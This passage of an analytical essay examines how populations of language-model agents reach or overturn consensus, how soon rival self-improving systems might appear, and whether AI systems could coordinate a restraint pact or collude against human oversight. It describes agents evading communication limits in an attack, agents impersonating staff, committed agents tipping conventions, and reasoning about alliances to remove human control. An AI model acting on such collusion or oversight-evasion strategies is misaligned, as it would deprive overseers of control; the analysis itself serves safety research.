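The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and his co-authors call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and if β is very large, it always sides with the majority. Of the ten models they fitted, only GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow the formula well.

### Why agreement needs a β above 1

A small majority can either grow or fade, and β determines which.

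1. If all the agents chose again while looking at the same list, the new value of *m* would on average be 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(β*m*).
2. The majority therefore grows if tanh(β*m*) is larger than *m*, and shrinks if it is smaller.
3. When *m* is close to 0, tanh(β*m*) is almost equal to β*m*.
4. So a small majority grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1.

When the group is split 55 to 45 and β is 2, each agent has a 60% chance of joining the larger side, so that side grows. When β is 0.5, the chance is only 52.5%, which is too low to keep the larger side at 55%, so the group drifts back to an even split.

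Unanimity requires a higher β. With a β of 2, an agent still picks the other option about 2% of the time when everyone else agrees. A group of 20 will often be unanimous, but a group of 1,000 will nearly always include about 20 dissenters. The expected number of dissenters among *N* agents is roughly *N*e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln *N*. This threshold is 2.3 for 100 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 5.2 for 30,000. The paper derives the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations.

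That threshold rises slowly, so very large groups could agree if β stayed high. But for most of the models, β fell as the group grew. The critical group size is where the falling β meets the rising threshold. Above that size, giving a group more time hardly helps, because the time it needs to agree grows exponentially with its size.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
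| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 |

Critical sizes grew roughly exponentially with models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. They treat this number as the size of the largest human group that can agree without rules or institutions. By this standard, the two strongest models in the table can agree in larger groups than people can.

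The comparison is loose. Dunbar's number describes relationships people maintain over time, while the agents chose between two letters and could see everyone's current choice. The study did not test people on the same task, and people who could count the names on a list might easily agree with a thousand others.

### A limit on reading long lists

To test whether β falls because models miscount long lists, De Marzo and his co-authors asked the models which letter appeared more often in a sequence. On nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the worst at agreeing. Accuracy also held up fairly well as lists got longer. The researchers concluded that the limit came from the social nature of the task and not just from poor counting.

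In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) gave the original prompt to six models, some of them much newer, and came to a different conclusion. When one side had a three-to-one majority, the models always followed it, however long the list was. They had trouble only with weak majorities. Itkin therefore interprets β as a measure of how well a model detects a slight imbalance in a long list. A model that based its choice on the ratio between the two sides would do as well with 550 against 450 as with 55 against 45, and its β would not fall.

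| Model | What happened to β in larger groups | Size at which β falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Stayed at the maximum | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Stayed at the maximum | None |
| DeepSeek-chat | Stayed near 1.9 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Fell slowly | About 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fell | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | Fell | About 900 |

These sizes are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Itkin counts a group as able to agree until β drops to 1, while the original study requires unanimity. By the stricter standard, DeepSeek's β of 1.9 would be enough for only about 45 agents if the formula were exact, but it probably isn't for large majorities. At a β of 1.9, it predicts that an agent will join a three-to-one majority 87% of the time, but Itkin's agents always did. A group that reached such a majority would probably go on to full agreement.

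Itkin then added the totals for each side to GPT-4o's prompt, and its β stopped falling. This suggests that counting the opinions in the list was the difficult step. But β also stayed level when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to choose one. So the model could apparently find the majority when asked to, but did not do so reliably when choosing for itself. That result fits the original study's counting test better than it fits a pure limit on reading.

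Either way, the limit looks easy to remove. Models that count reliably should have no critical group size in this game, and the two strongest recent models tested behaved as this predicts. A weaker model could use a simple program to count for it. Itkin worked alone and measured individual responses instead of running full populations of live models, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, critical sizes from 2024 models are a poor basis for hoping that large numbers will keep AI agents from agreeing.

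### Agents that meet in pairs

Agents in a large population often won't know what all the others are doing. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs. Each chooses a word, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran this game with four models and eleven pairs of words. Large groups of live models would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. In direct comparisons, the simulated agents behaved much like the real models.

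Populations almost always agreed, whatever their size. The main exceptions were large populations of Llama 3.1 agents, which stayed mixed when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Size generally didn't limit agreement, which fits Itkin's explanation because agents in this game don't have more to read as the population grows.

The winner was more predictable in larger populations. A few chance matches early on could decide the outcome in small populations, but in large ones chance averaged out and the same word won every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 100% in the largest. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

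Populations sometimes settled on a word that a single agent did not prefer. A Llama agent with no history leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". A developer therefore can't predict what a large population will settle on just by asking one agent.

### Stuck on the less favoured option

Most real choices are not between two meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, returned to the game in which agents see everyone's opinion, this time with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. They added a term *h* to the formula for a model's own leaning:

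*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

A positive *h* pulls agents towards the first option whatever the others choose. If β is high and *h* is small, a population that starts on the less favoured option can stay there for a very long time. When β is 2, this can happen even if each agent would pick the favoured option up to 74% of the time when the others are evenly split.

One test asked 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B to choose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. When the copies started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 90% started on the side of biological sex classification, virtually every run ended there. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, the same model ended up favouring renewables from any starting point. The formula implies that Gemma could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini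 and 30% for ChatGPT, both commercial models.

Temporary pressure can have the same lasting effect. When 35 stubborn agents joined the 50 copies of Gemma and argued only for biological sex classification, the population switched, and it stayed switched after they left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. ("Argued" is too strong a word for what they did, which was simply to appear on the list with a fixed opinion.)

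### How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention

The critical mass is the smallest share of a population that can overturn a settled choice by always making a different one. Experiments with people have put it at 25%, and theoretical models at 10% to 40%. There is no single figure for AI agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass in the naming game, using eight words for emotions and four fairly small models that anyone can download.

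In a population of DeepSeek agents that had settled on "sadness", having 3% of agents committed to "joy" was enough to move everyone to it. Moving them back took more than 63%. The thresholds for "joy" and "anger" were closer together, at 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. Agents that had settled on "trust" drifted to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse that change. The strength of a convention therefore depends on the competing option as well as on the model.

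The critical mass also changes with population size. In small groups it varies from run to run, because a few chance meetings can matter a lot. As the population grows, the critical mass may rise or fall before it levels off at a fixed share. An attacker still needs more agents in a larger population. If the share is 3%, for example, the attacker needs 3 agents out of 100 or 900 out of 30,000.

When moving a population directly from one word to another is too hard, an attacker may be able to use committed agents to move it first to a third word that is easier to reach, and then to the target. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible this way. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total share of committed agents than the direct route. Committed agents could also often stop early, once the population would finish the change without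 them. Stopping too early sometimes left the population on a word that nobody had promoted.

Even if the critical mass were 30%, a restraint agreement might not survive 29% of its members cheating. Committed agents in the naming game do harm only by changing what the others choose, and everyone loses points when choices don't match. A system that secretly improves itself doesn't need others to follow it, and may gain most when none do. These experiments also used copies of a single model, while the parties to a restraint agreement would probably be different systems.

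### Who meets whom

In both naming-game studies, any agent could meet any other, so 10,000 agents could form about 50 million possible pairs. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) limited which others each agent could meet, in simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

Agreement usually took longer when agents had fewer contacts. With four contacts each, populations based on the model QwQ-32B took 1.3 to 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. With 16 contacts each, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair of words, even though 10,000 agents then had only 80,000 links between them. A large population can therefore agree almost as fast without most of its possible links, at least when its members have no reason to check up on one another.

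Giving agents fewer contacts occasionally helped them settle on a common choice. Llama agents never settled on "old" or "young" in a large mixed population, but they always did when each had four fixed contacts. They failed again when the researchers reshuffled the contacts before every meeting, so the benefit came from meeting the same partners repeatedly. The other difficult pair, "less" and "more", remained unsettled in all the larger populations.

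The network of contacts between agents could also change which option they settled on. GPT-4o agents chose "she" over "he" in every run with 10,000 or more agents when any two agents could interact, but 100,000 agents with four contacts each settled on "he" every time.

The agents' contacts also affect how easily committed agents can take over. The table gives the median critical mass for 10,000 agents, with the committed ones placed at random. The favoured word is the one a fully mixed population tends to choose.

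| Model | To overturn the favoured word, if everyone can meet | The same, with four contacts each | To overturn the other word, if everyone can meet | The same, with four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Limiting contacts made both words easier to overturn for GPT-4o and Phi-4, so tests where all agents can meet would overstate how stable their conventions are. But it made Llama's favoured word harder to overturn. The medians leave out a few Llama cases in which the population abandoned the starting word without any committed agents.

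The committed agents' position in the network mattered more than the number of contacts. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median critical mass was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 3% when they had the most. An agent with many contacts takes part in more meetings, so its choice reaches more of the population. Passaro and colleagues found this order in every condition they tested.

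One drawback of relying on a coordinator is that someone who wants to change what the team does may need to take over only that one agent.

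## What happens to an early agreement as more systems appear?

In those experiments, the whole population was present from the start. Self-improving systems would arrive one after another, and Salib thinks an agreement among the first few could break down as people build more. How soon more systems would appear after the first few depends mostly on how closely AI developers follow one another, which researchers already measure.

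### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points converts roughly into months. The table shows this conversion for seven leading developers, using scores Epoch AI published in late May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind the leader |
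|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.1 |

The order of the top four is uncertain. Epoch's range for OpenAI's model is 155.8 to 167.5 and its range for Meta's is 151.5 to 163.7, so Meta could have been ahead. The table also leaves out some developers, including xAI and DeepSeek. The race was still close in September, when Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, less than two months apart.

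Leads are also short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, but that the top model then changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. This exaggerates how often companies overtook one another, because it counts models rather than companies. For example, Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models goes from o1-mini to o1 and later from o3 to o3-pro, all made by OpenAI.

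Newcomers could also start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, they found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model. This test is generous, since the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5% of resampled scores. When it had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

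Edwards and Emberson think their estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Leading companies also sometimes keep their best models to themselves. In October, Lee and Barry estimated the lag in hacking skill at six to seven months.

A reasonable guess is that one developer would be alone for a few months, and that perhaps half a year would pass before the weights of a similarly capable model became public. After that, the parties to an agreement could no longer count their potential rivals, because anyone might have downloaded the weights.

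### Whether chips would keep the numbers down

Anyone who downloads a capable model still needs chips to improve it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few organisations could spend that much. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This compares two sites rather than countries or companies, but it gives some idea of how unevenly chips are spread.

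A developer with 7% of the leader's chips might do more than 7% as much research. If it ran 7% as many automated researchers, the formula for parallel research would give it 26% of the leader's output when λ is 0.5, and 14% when λ is 0.75. It could also copy methods the leader had published. A shortage of chips would therefore slow a newcomer but might not keep it out, especially as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability.

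Copies of existing systems can multiply much faster than the number of developers grows. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a company keeps firm control of its chips, most of the extra copies don't become new parties to the agreement, but more things can go wrong inside each party.

### From one system to seven

Suppose that the first self-improving system appears on 1 March 2028, the month by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The date is arbitrary, and the illustration needs several more assumptions:

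- A system can improve itself once it reaches a fixed score on Epoch's index.
- The seven developers are as far apart as they were in May 2026.
- Each follower gains 14 points a year, whatever the leader does.
- Each developer builds one such system, and nobody stops.

The two columns after the main case show the results if the followers move twice as fast or half as fast. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled makes the faster case plausible. The slower case might apply if benchmarks understate the gaps or if followers run short of chips.

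| By the end of | Systems in the main case | If followers are twice as fast | If followers are half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| May 2028 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| September 2028 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| December 2028 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| July 2029 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the main case, the first system is alone for about ten weeks, and there are no more than four systems for nearly seven months. The second period shrinks to a little over three months if followers are twice as fast and grows to about thirteen if they are half as fast. If aligning a successor takes years, as it has taken people, most of the pause would have to hold among seven or more systems.

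Benchmarks may be a poor guide to when a system can improve itself. In November Epoch tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that topped the index at the time. The last step to self-improvement could depend on an ability the index doesn't measure, such as judging which experiments are worth running. One developer might build a system with that ability a year before the others, or several might do so in the same month.

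The third assumption is also doubtful, because followers learn from leaders and might slow down if the leading systems stopped producing new ideas to copy. But assuming that each developer builds only one system errs in the other direction. With a new top model every seven weeks, the leaders would produce about five more between March and early November.

Some of the new systems would replace ones that had signed the agreement, so it might lose several of its original members by the end of the year. Their successors would not be bound by it unless someone had made sure they would keep the old promises, which a system can't do if it can't align its successor.

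### What a newcomer changes

The existing members first have to find a newcomer, which may be difficult if its developer has not announced it. They then have to reach it and verify that it is what it claims to be. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's safety test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, so a message that appears to come from a newly capable system is weak evidence that one exists.

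Checking also takes more work. If every member inspects every other, going from four systems to seven raises the number of pairs from 6 to 21.

The chance of a breach also grows with the number of members and the length of the agreement. If each system has a 1% chance per month of breaking the agreement (an invented figure), a one-year pause on the main schedule has a 59% chance of holding and a two-year pause has a 25% chance. If the group had stopped growing at four, the chances would be 67% and 42%. The late arrivals have little effect in the first year, because they are present for only a few months of it, but a large effect in the second.

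Those figures treat breaches as accidents, but a newcomer may also have more to gain from a deliberate breach than the founders did. While the leaders are racing, a developer seven months behind tends to stay seven months behind. If the leaders pause and it keeps working, it catches up after seven months and then pulls ahead. The early agreement therefore gives followers a chance to lead that they would not otherwise have. A developer just behind the leaders might support a pause in principle but insist that it start a little later.

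Newcomers may also fear self-improvement less. In the earlier game between A and B, a system that thinks its successor is at least 60% likely to share its aims gains by going first, however much it trusts the others. If systems differ so widely that each one's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, each has a 40% chance of reaching that threshold.

| Number of systems | Average estimate of the most confident system | Chance that every system is below 60% |
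|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 13% |
| 7 | 88% | 3% |

Any one system can break the agreement, so whether it holds depends on the system most confident about its successor. A larger group is likely to contain a more confident system, even though the average confidence is the same. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It applies even if the most confident system is wrong about its successor. The agreement would be more likely to hold if every system learned from the same evidence, because their estimates would then be closer together.

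The existing members can threaten to resume improving themselves if a newcomer defects, and a newcomer with a fraction of their chips would probably lose the resulting race. The threat is believable because, in that game, a system does better by racing than by holding back once the other side has started. The threat works only if the members notice the defection in time. At the ordinary rate of 14 points a year, a newcomer would gain about one point from a secret month of progress, which the others could make up, but self-improvement might be much faster.

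A record of cooperation would also help, since Weber's groups grew more successfully when newcomers joined one at a time and knew that everyone before them had cooperated. The main schedule is less orderly because the second and third systems arrive within two weeks of each other. If the first systems had already merged, each newcomer would deal with only one party, but systems that could merge safely would no longer need the pause.

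If the early systems obstructed human AI research, as Salib suggests they might, this would slow the arrival of newcomers but probably wouldn't make the agreement last. Even halving the followers' speed would delay the seventh system by only eight months, from November 2028 to July 2029. The obstruction would also have to work at every serious developer, including those in other countries, and people who discovered it would have a strong reason to shut down the systems responsible.

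### A few laboratories, not several dozen

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib counts several dozen human laboratories when he compares AI systems with people, but far fewer lead the field. In May 2026, the top four American companies on the index were within about four points of one another. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

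The leading group of human developers is therefore about as small as the groups of three, five or seven that Salib imagines. If a small number were enough for coordination, these companies should have found it fairly easy to slow down together.

The companies' record in 2026 is not encouraging. Two months after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, each company had a newer model at the top of Epoch's index. Several of the clearest acts of restraint were unilateral, such as OpenAI's pause in some of its training and Anthropic's 14-day rule. Amodei asked Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

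The gaps between developers may help explain this. The next table shows how many of the other six developers could catch a leader that stopped alone, assuming they started from their May 2026 positions and kept gaining 14 points a year.

| Length of the leader's pause | Developers that could catch up |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 |
| 60 days | 0 |
| 90 days | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 |
| 9 months | 6 |

The leader would lose about half a point if it stopped completely for 14 days, and it could do this without anyone's agreement. If it stopped for 90 days, it could lose first place. Longer pauses therefore need more parties to agree, and a nine-month pause needs all seven. Having only a few systems at the front doesn't make agreement much easier if a second group is close behind.

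Salib makes a similar point about China. American companies say they can't stop because Chinese competitors would continue, and he thinks the concern is reasonable because international law offers no good way to enforce a promise to pause. The gap between American and Chinese models has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so an American pause could last a few months before Chinese competition became a pressing problem.

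Human developers are an imperfect comparison. They have investors to satisfy, and competition law may make them wary of agreeing with rivals to hold back. They also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a company's directors don't usually expect their own product to replace them, as the AI systems in Salib's argument do. A few months is also a short time to negotiate an agreement. The events of 2026 still make it hard to argue that a small group of AI systems would succeed because it was small, though they don't prove that it would fail. Salib's case therefore has to rest more on the systems' fear of their successors or on their ability to verify one another's plans.

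### Do numbers and variety protect people?

If agreements get harder as systems multiply, so should plots against people. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued this for years. He says that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea of getting trustworthy answers from many untrustworthy systems that check one another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes a chapter on the idea, and Drexler returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

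Drexler would divide a large task among many systems rather than hand it to one very capable system. Several different models would propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan using these criticisms, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would monitor the work. A critic succeeds by exposing a bad proposal, so a deceptive plan would have to get past every critic.

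He lists six conditions that affect whether the systems could collude. The attack that OpenAI's agents organised in July provides a rough test.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The July message board |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | About 1,200 agents |
| A plan that survives defectors | A plan that fails unless everyone joins | The attack went ahead without some of the agents |
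| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Nearly all copies of one model, with similar tasks |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Anyone on the board could post and read |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see | Days of visible posts |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Agents posted what they learned |

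The number of agents was the only condition that favoured the people in charge, and it helped them little. This supports Drexler's emphasis on the other conditions. He says only that more systems *can* make collusion harder, and he puts at least as much weight on the systems being different and having opposed roles. Pricing agents also colluded less when they differed in patience or access to data.

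The July incident also points to a weakness in Drexler's proposal. OpenAI had designed its system to limit communication between agents, but the agents got around the limits. Drexler considers his conditions practical because engineers have other reasons to want them. For example, independent critics improve answers, and fixed models that keep no memory between problems give more stable results. But companies also have reasons to want the opposite. Agents get more done when they share notes, as the experiments with shared memory showed, and running thousands of copies of the best model is simpler than building many different ones.

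Variety among critics matters because it makes their failures independent. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive plan. Twenty critics that decide independently will expose it about 99% of the time, while twenty copies that always decide alike have the same 20% chance as a single critic.

The same design choices would hinder a restraint agreement. A system that can't contact its rivals, remember earlier dealings or observe what others do could not join a pause, let alone enforce one. People who followed Drexler's advice would be safer from collusion, but they could not count on AI systems to restrain one another.

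### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that very capable AI would probably destroy humanity, thinks Drexler's checks would fail against systems much more intelligent than people. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by defecting, he considers it hubris to expect people to be clever enough to make them defect anyway. The systems might find a way to cooperate that nobody had thought of. He suggests that each system could imagine a range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely such minds are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. Cutting communication between the systems would not prevent this, because they would not need to exchange messages.

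People couldn't join such an arrangement, in his view, because they can't predict the systems well enough to know when to trust them.

One good objection is that each of the twenty systems has a reason to confess before another does, since people would probably stop using a system they caught deceiving them. Suppose a successful plot is worth 10 points to each system, exposing it is worth 4, and staying silent while another system exposes it is worth 0. Each system then stays silent only if it sees more than a 40% chance that all the others will too. With one partner, it needs to be just over 40% sure of that partner, but with nineteen it needs to be about 95% sure of each one, if they decide independently.

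Yudkowsky would presumably answer that systems far more capable than people could be that sure of one another. Much of the dispute is about whether they could, and nobody has tested this with such systems.

Competition for resources makes a lasting alliance between systems with different aims less likely, but it doesn't rule out a temporary one. Each system may want most of the world for its own purposes, and would turn on the others once it was strong enough. Some might also prefer to side with people. But even two systems that disagree about everything could both prefer an even chance of winning later to the certainty that people will switch them both off now. A brief alliance could be enough to remove human control.

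Drexler responds that dismissing a promising approach to safety takes something close to a proof, and that general remarks about how clever the systems are don't provide one. Yudkowsky accepts that no proof is likely. He also grants that some groups of twenty would include a defector, and that people might manage to keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. But he worries that someone else might build stronger systems a few months later.

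Drexler thinks the weaker systems could be very useful in the meantime, excelling at limited jobs in engineering, planning and testing defences, and helping people prepare for stronger systems. So the two agree more than they first appear to about systems only slightly beyond human ability. They differ more over whether a few months or years of help from such systems would be enough. The gap of four to seven months between the best developers and the rest also matters here, because it leaves little time to build anything large.

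An intermediate view is that the outcome depends on the systems' design and number. On this view, collusion is very unlikely in a large, carefully built group, but two systems with few restrictions would almost certainly learn to collude as they became more capable. This would be a problem for AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If both systems colluded to convince the judge of something false, neither would point out the error.

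Designers can also give AI a role where collusion would achieve little. For example, an AI system can suggest where to look for a mathematical proof while a simple program checks every step. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make a false proof pass, whether it comes from one system or a hundred working together. This works only for questions whose answers a simple program can check. It would be hard to check a company's strategy or a treaty this way.

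### Could coordination grow gradually within the law?

Drexler and Yudkowsky write mostly about systems far beyond human ability. Some people expect the ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to differ between systems, and they doubt that it follows automatically from intelligence. When people hand over important decisions to AI, the systems might be only modestly better at coordinating than people. In that case, groups of AI systems would gain influence slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

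Supporters of this view also expect AI systems to work within existing law. Parties with different aims and unequal power often prefer trade and compromise to fighting, because even the strong can lose a lot by fighting. A group whose members coordinate unusually well doesn't have to bring down the whole legal system, any more than a close-knit company or family does today. The systems would also have varied interests, and many might be doing well under existing arrangements and would resist a group that tried to overthrow those arrangements.

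Systems this varied could still cooperate. A system that sells advertising in the United States and one that works for the Chinese military have little in common, but each might have something to offer the other. Their trade could be harmless, or it could help both escape supervision.

Behaviour can change suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Full cooperation appeared abruptly in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, and participation in the July attack also jumped within a day. Overseers watching for a slow rise in coordination might have seen very little beforehand.

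The case for law is stronger while AI systems are still roughly equal in power. A company obeys a court partly because the state is much stronger than any company, and a system that had secretly improved itself might no longer be so much weaker than the state. Under present law, AI systems can't sign contracts in their own names, so no court would enforce an agreement among several of them to hold back. The companies that own them could sign a contract instead, which would bind the companies but constrain the systems only as far as the companies could control them.
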